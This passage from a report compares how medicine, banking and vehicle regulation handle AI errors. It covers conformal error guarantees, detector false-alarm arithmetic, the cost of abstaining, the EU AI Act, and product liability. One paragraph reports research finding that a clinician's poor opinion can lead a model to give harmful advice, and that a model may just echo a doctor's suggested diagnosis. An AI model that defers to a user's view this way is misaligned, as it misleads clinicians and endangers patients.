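Suppose an answer has three correct claims, scored 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and one wrong claim, scored 0.60. Removing the wrong claim requires a cutoff of 0.60, which also removes the correct claim scored 0.40. With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the method uses the 90th-lowest cutoff, and at least 90% of new answers should then contain no wrong claims. In general, if there are n labelled answers and a share α of answers may contain an error, the method uses the cutoff at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

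For a limit of 0.1%, that position lies beyond the end of the list unless there are at least 999 labelled answers. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by deleting everything. An empty note meets the guarantee because it contains no false claims. The guarantee therefore has to come with a measure of what the method removes.

The guarantee assumes that new answers and the labelled ones are drawn at random from the same population. Model updates, new hospitals and successive camera frames can break that assumption, just as they weaken ordinary test results. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate. If 5% of answers about routine cases and 55% of answers about complicated cases contain an error, the overall rate is 10% when one case in ten is complicated. This would satisfy a 10% limit, even though more than half of the answers about complicated cases contain an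 error.

### A detector that catches 80% of errors

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A detector flags 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the 950 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The error rate among released answers is 10 ÷ 865, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% before. But 95 of the 135 flags, or 70%, are false alarms. If a person takes five minutes to check each flag, the review takes about 11 hours, compared with 83 for all 1,000 answers. If that person wrongly clears a tenth of the 40 real errors, 14 errors get through instead of 10.

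False alarms make up a larger share of flags as the model improves. If only 5 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same detector catches 4 of them and flags about 100 correct ones, so 96% of its flags are false alarms. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss flags without checking them.

A test on real reports fits this pattern. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a language model that checked 800 consecutive reports, in which the researchers identified 117 errors, a rate of 14.6%. The model was correct in 56.5% of its flags. With errors at a rate of 14.6%, the detector in the example would have been correct in about 58% of its flags, so the radiology tool's better record may be due more to the number of errors in the reports than to a better detector. The researchers also found that review with the tool was faster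 than human proofreading alone, so a detector with a high share of false alarms can still be useful if people can dismiss them quickly.

### What it costs to abstain

A system can also withhold every flagged answer. In the example, it would withhold 135 answers to prevent 40 errors, which is worthwhile if an error is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as a withheld answer (135 ÷ 40).

When a medical chatbot abstains, it may refer the patient for an appointment. At 15 minutes each, the 95 needless referrals would take up nearly 24 hours of appointments, and other patients would wait longer. That delay is easy to justify if the errors avoided are missed heart attacks, but hard to justify if they are wrong names for harmless rashes.

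When a bank's model abstains, an analyst usually has to open the filing, which delays the report. Checking the 95 false alarms would take about 32 hours at 20 minutes each. The delay may do no harm if the report is due next week, but the bank could lose the deal if an offer expires that evening.

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in 100 seconds. If it stopped at every flag, it would stop 135 times in that period. Even one false alarm in 10,000 decisions would cause 3.6 needless stops an hour, each risking a rear-end crash. Stopping therefore has to be a last resort. For most doubtful detections, the car has to slow down slightly or rely on its other sensors. Developers also need a far lower rate of false alarms than a clinic or a bank does.

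### Why two checks can fail together

Adding a second detector that also catches 80% of errors could reduce the ten released errors to two, but only if the two detectors' misses are independent. If both use the same model, they may share a gap in its training data or misread the same ambiguous sentence. If they also use the same search system, they may rely on the same wrong document. In the worst case, the second detector misses the same ten errors. It could still flag another 10% of the 855 correct answers, giving the user about 86 more false alarms without catching any more errors.

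A doctor and a model aren't fully independent either. In Cusacovich and colleagues' experiment, the doctors often made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions. A doctor's opinion can also influence the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* compares a model's answers to a case with and without a clinician's opinion, and finds that a poor opinion can lead the model to give harmful advice. If a doctor types in a suspected diagnosis and the model agrees, it may only be repeating the doctor's view.

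One remedy is to have the doctor and the model judge the case separately, then combine their answers by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this improves accuracy. For automatic checks, developers can use models from different families, as the traffic-light trial did, and different sources. They can also test whether two checks miss the same errors by giving both the same 50 planted errors. If each check misses ten and the misses are independent, both checks should miss about two of the same errors. If they miss eight or nine of the same errors, the second check adds very little.

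## Do the differences between sectors follow the risks?

The differences between sectors only partly follow the risks. The danger of an error explains why a driverless car needs more evidence than a car with a driver watching the road. It doesn't explain why the United States reviewed an insulin app before sale but requires no such review of a driverless taxi's ability to detect pedestrians. The kinds of products each regulator was already used to approving explain more of the differences than the danger does. Who bears the harm from errors explains some of the rules for banks, but not those for medical scribes, whose vendors need little proof even though patients suffer the injuries.

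### Speed, severity and reversibility

If regulators set rules according to the risks, they would ask for the most proof where an error does serious, permanent harm before anyone can correct it. The UN rules for vehicles fit this pattern because they require a safety case for the whole driving task when no driver is there to correct mistakes.

US oversight of insulin apps and robotaxis is the reverse of what the risks would suggest. The FDA reviewed UpDoc, an insulin app, before sale, although the app limits its own dose changes. A robotaxi that misses a pedestrian can kill within seconds, yet no federal agency has to review its perception system before it carries passengers.

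Severity doesn't separate a scribe from a medical device either, because a note that records 50 mg instead of 5 mg can injure a patient as badly as a program that recommends 50 mg. A doctor who heard the conversation could plausibly catch more of a scribe's errors, which would be a reason to regulate scribes more lightly. But the device rules don't apply to a scribe that is not a device, even if nobody has measured what share of its errors users catch.

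### The EU's AI Act in three sectors

The EU's AI Act allows a cleaner comparison because the same lawmakers covered all three sectors in one law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed the Act's timetable, entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Act's main accuracy requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The table combines the adopted amendments with the product lists in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

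| | Medical devices | Credit scoring of individuals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the Act | Annex I, Section A: products under both the Act and their own law | Annex III: a list of high-risk uses | Annex I, Section B: products mainly under their own law |
| Accuracy | An "appropriate" level, declared to users | The same | No direct requirement; vehicle law is due to adopt matching ones |
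| Start date | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | None in the Act |

Lawmakers had planned to apply these requirements from August 2026, or August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The European Union attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities' preparations running late. Credit-scoring models must now comply eight months before AI that reads medical scans, although the scan-reading AI poses the greater physical danger.

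Credit scoring is on the list because a wrong score can shut someone out of an essential service. This fits the hazard explanation if lost access counts as harm. The explanation fits less well with the financial uses that the list leaves out, such as an AI agent that could send $48.2 million to the wrong account, a chatbot that misstates a fee, or a model that scores companies.

The high-risk medical category is also limited to AI that is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law must require an outside body to assess the product. An AI scribe that only writes notes is therefore likely to fall outside it.

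The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must declare the system's level of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't mention hallucination.

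According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The state of the art could be a lenient test. If the best products all invent something in 5% of their reports, a new product with the same rate would pass that test, however many patients its errors harm.

A declared accuracy also needs a unit. If a device drafts scan reports of 30 sentences, and each sentence independently has a 98% chance of being correct, about 45% of the reports will contain an error. The manufacturer could then describe the same device as 98% accurate, counting sentences, or 55% accurate, counting reports.

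Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect can remain exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank could keep using a credit-scoring model from 2026 without meeting the accuracy rule, but a major redesign to correct the model's faults would bring it under the rule. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Vehicles fall outside most of the AI Act, but their rules aren't necessarily weaker. The EU's separate regulation on driverless systems, as first published, included a suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours. That is more specific about acceptable harm than the AI Act is for healthcare or finance.

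### What regulators were already used to approving

EU countries already had authorities that approve each type of vehicle before sale, and lawmakers left AI in vehicles mainly to them. In July 2026, lawmakers moved industrial machinery into the same part of the Act to avoid overlapping rules, although the machines were no less dangerous than before.

Medical devices could follow. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them. The July amendments left them where they were, but the Commission can now limit particular AI Act requirements for devices if device law gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements. These choices depend on how well an existing regulator covers the product, not on how much harm a hallucination could do.

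Existing regulatory practices also shape the requirements in healthcare and finance. Health systems license doctors separately from devices, so a doctor's signature on a note can be accepted in place of evidence that the software that drafted it is reliable. Bank supervisors have long inspected firms' controls, so they ask how a bank validates a model and let the bank set its own error limit.

British and American bank supervisors both traditionally inspect firms' controls, so tradition can't explain why SR 26-2 excludes generative models while Britain's principles can include them. The American agencies said they excluded these models because the technology is new and changing rapidly, but British supervisors face the same conditions. Regulators can also depart from tradition. The UN rules, for example, rely less on fixed tests of the vehicle and more on audits of the manufacturer.

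### Who pays for a false note, a wrong answer or a crash?

A patient harmed by a false note from an AI scribe would usually claim against the doctor or hospital for negligence, and would have to show that signing the note was careless. Whether the scribe's vendor pays anything may depend on its contract with the hospital.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, gives patients another way to seek compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, advises companies to treat the inclusion of software as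 a "fundamental shift".

The patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. If the doctor also made a mistake by signing the note, the vendor still owes the patient the same amount. The vendor can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

The vendor could still argue that the scribe was not defective, because its instructions told doctors to check every note. A court would have to consider those instructions and how doctors could reasonably be expected to use the product. If the vendor knows that busy doctors skim the notes, a warning to read them carefully may not be enough.

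Patients get some help in proving a defect. A court must presume one if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A scribe outside the device rules has fewer mandatory rules to meet, so its exemption before sale can also make a patient's claim harder to prove afterwards.

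A customer misled by a bank's chatbot gets much less protection from the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as an unexpected fee, so the customer would have to rely on consumer protection, contract or misrepresentation law. Such a claim succeeded against an airline in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot. But few people will bring a claim over a $10 fee, so a bank may never have to pay for many small errors.

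A driverless car has no driver who could share the blame for a crash. The motor insurer may pay first. In Britain, for example, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. In the EU, an injured person could also claim against the manufacturer under the directive. If the car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and the driver behind was following too closely, the directive lets a court reduce that driver's compensation because they were partly at fault.

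Who bears the loss from an error helps to explain the American rules for banks. If a bank's internal forecast is wrong, the bank usually bears the first loss, so it has a reason to set a sensible limit itself. When customers bear the loss, as with a misstated interest rate, the law directly forbids misleading them.

By the same reasoning, scribe vendors should have to provide strict proof, since patients suffer the injuries and doctors are most likely to face the claims. Yet Britain and the United States mostly require less proof from scribe vendors than from device makers. The directive may give vendors selling in the EU a stronger reason to prevent errors, but only if injured patients can trace the harm to the software.

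### What falls on the developer of the foundation model

The company that builds a product on a foundation model carries more of the EU's duties than the company that developed the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must document the model's training, testing and evaluation results. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Developers of openly released models are exempt from these duties unless the models pose systemic risk, as defined in the AI Act. The article sets no required level of accuracy, which makes some sense because one product may use a model to write poems while another uses it to suggest drug doses.

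For high-risk systems, the amended Act also requires a written agreement between the company selling the system and the supplier of the model, specifying the information, technical access and other help the seller needs to comply with the Act. A maker of diagnostic software could use this agreement to get notice of model updates and time to repeat its tests. In its discussion paper, the FDA only suggests that model developers volunteer such information. The Act doesn't require such an agreement for a scribe or bank chatbot that isn't high-risk, so its maker has to negotiate one.

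The Product Liability Directive could make the model's developer pay as well, because it covers manufacturers of defective components, including intangible ones. The developer could escape liability by proving that the fault came from the design of the finished product, such as an instruction in the prompt never to leave a field blank. If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can settle their shares afterwards.

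Each could plausibly blame the other. The best evidence would come from running the same cases through the product before and after a model update, with everything else unchanged. If hallucinations rise sharply after the update, the product's own design is probably not the cause.

### Compared with what?

Some researchers object that strict standards can lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared two policies for automated cars. One allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other kept them off it until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modelled, the earlier start saved more lives, possibly hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

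Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, makes a similar case for medicine in *Compared with What?* (2024). He argues for judging AI against the care patients actually receive, and many patients struggle to find a primary care doctor. A chatbot that gives worse advice than a good doctor may still help someone who would otherwise get none.

Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist, has long objected to citing the lives automated cars might save in future as evidence that today's cars are safe. Consumer Reports takes a similar position when it asks for mileage data and independent verification of safety cases. On this view, a company must measure the benefit of the system it deploys, because AI on average, or a competitor's product, may perform very differently.

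Both sides' arguments depend on how the death rate of driverless cars compares with that of human drivers. Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving in a country with 3,000 road deaths a year. Each year of delay would lead to about 150 more deaths if their death rate is half that of human drivers, but would prevent about 150 if it is 50% higher. Kalra and Groves's result assumes cars that are already 10% safer than human drivers, so it is an argument against waiting until the cars are nearly perfect, not for deploying them without measuring their safety.

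Waymo's crash record supports expanding its service in similar conditions, but another company can't use it to show that its own cars are safe.

In medicine, the result also depends on who uses the product. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 people with a certain symptom need urgent care, and a chatbot refers 45 of them.

| | Referred without the chatbot | Referred with it | Change per 1,000 people |
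|---|---|---|---|
| People with no doctor | 20 | 45 | 25 more |
| People who would have seen a doctor | 48 | 45 | 3 fewer |

If half the users have no doctor, the chatbot does a lot of good. If only one in ten has no doctor, then for every 10,000 users it finds 25 more urgent cases among those without a doctor and misses 27 more among those with one. The developer could truthfully say that the chatbot helps people without access to care, even though it would do slightly more harm than good overall. A trial would have to record what each user would otherwise have done, which is harder than checking the chatbot's answers.

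Koopman's side has the stronger argument about evidence, because a benefit that nobody has measured can't justify a known risk. But regulators would go too far if they required proof of a low death rate before release. Such proof takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so the requirement would keep out safe cars along with dangerous ones. A limited release can resolve this if expansion depends on the early results. The release needs a comparison with what users would otherwise have had and a rule set in advance for when to stop.
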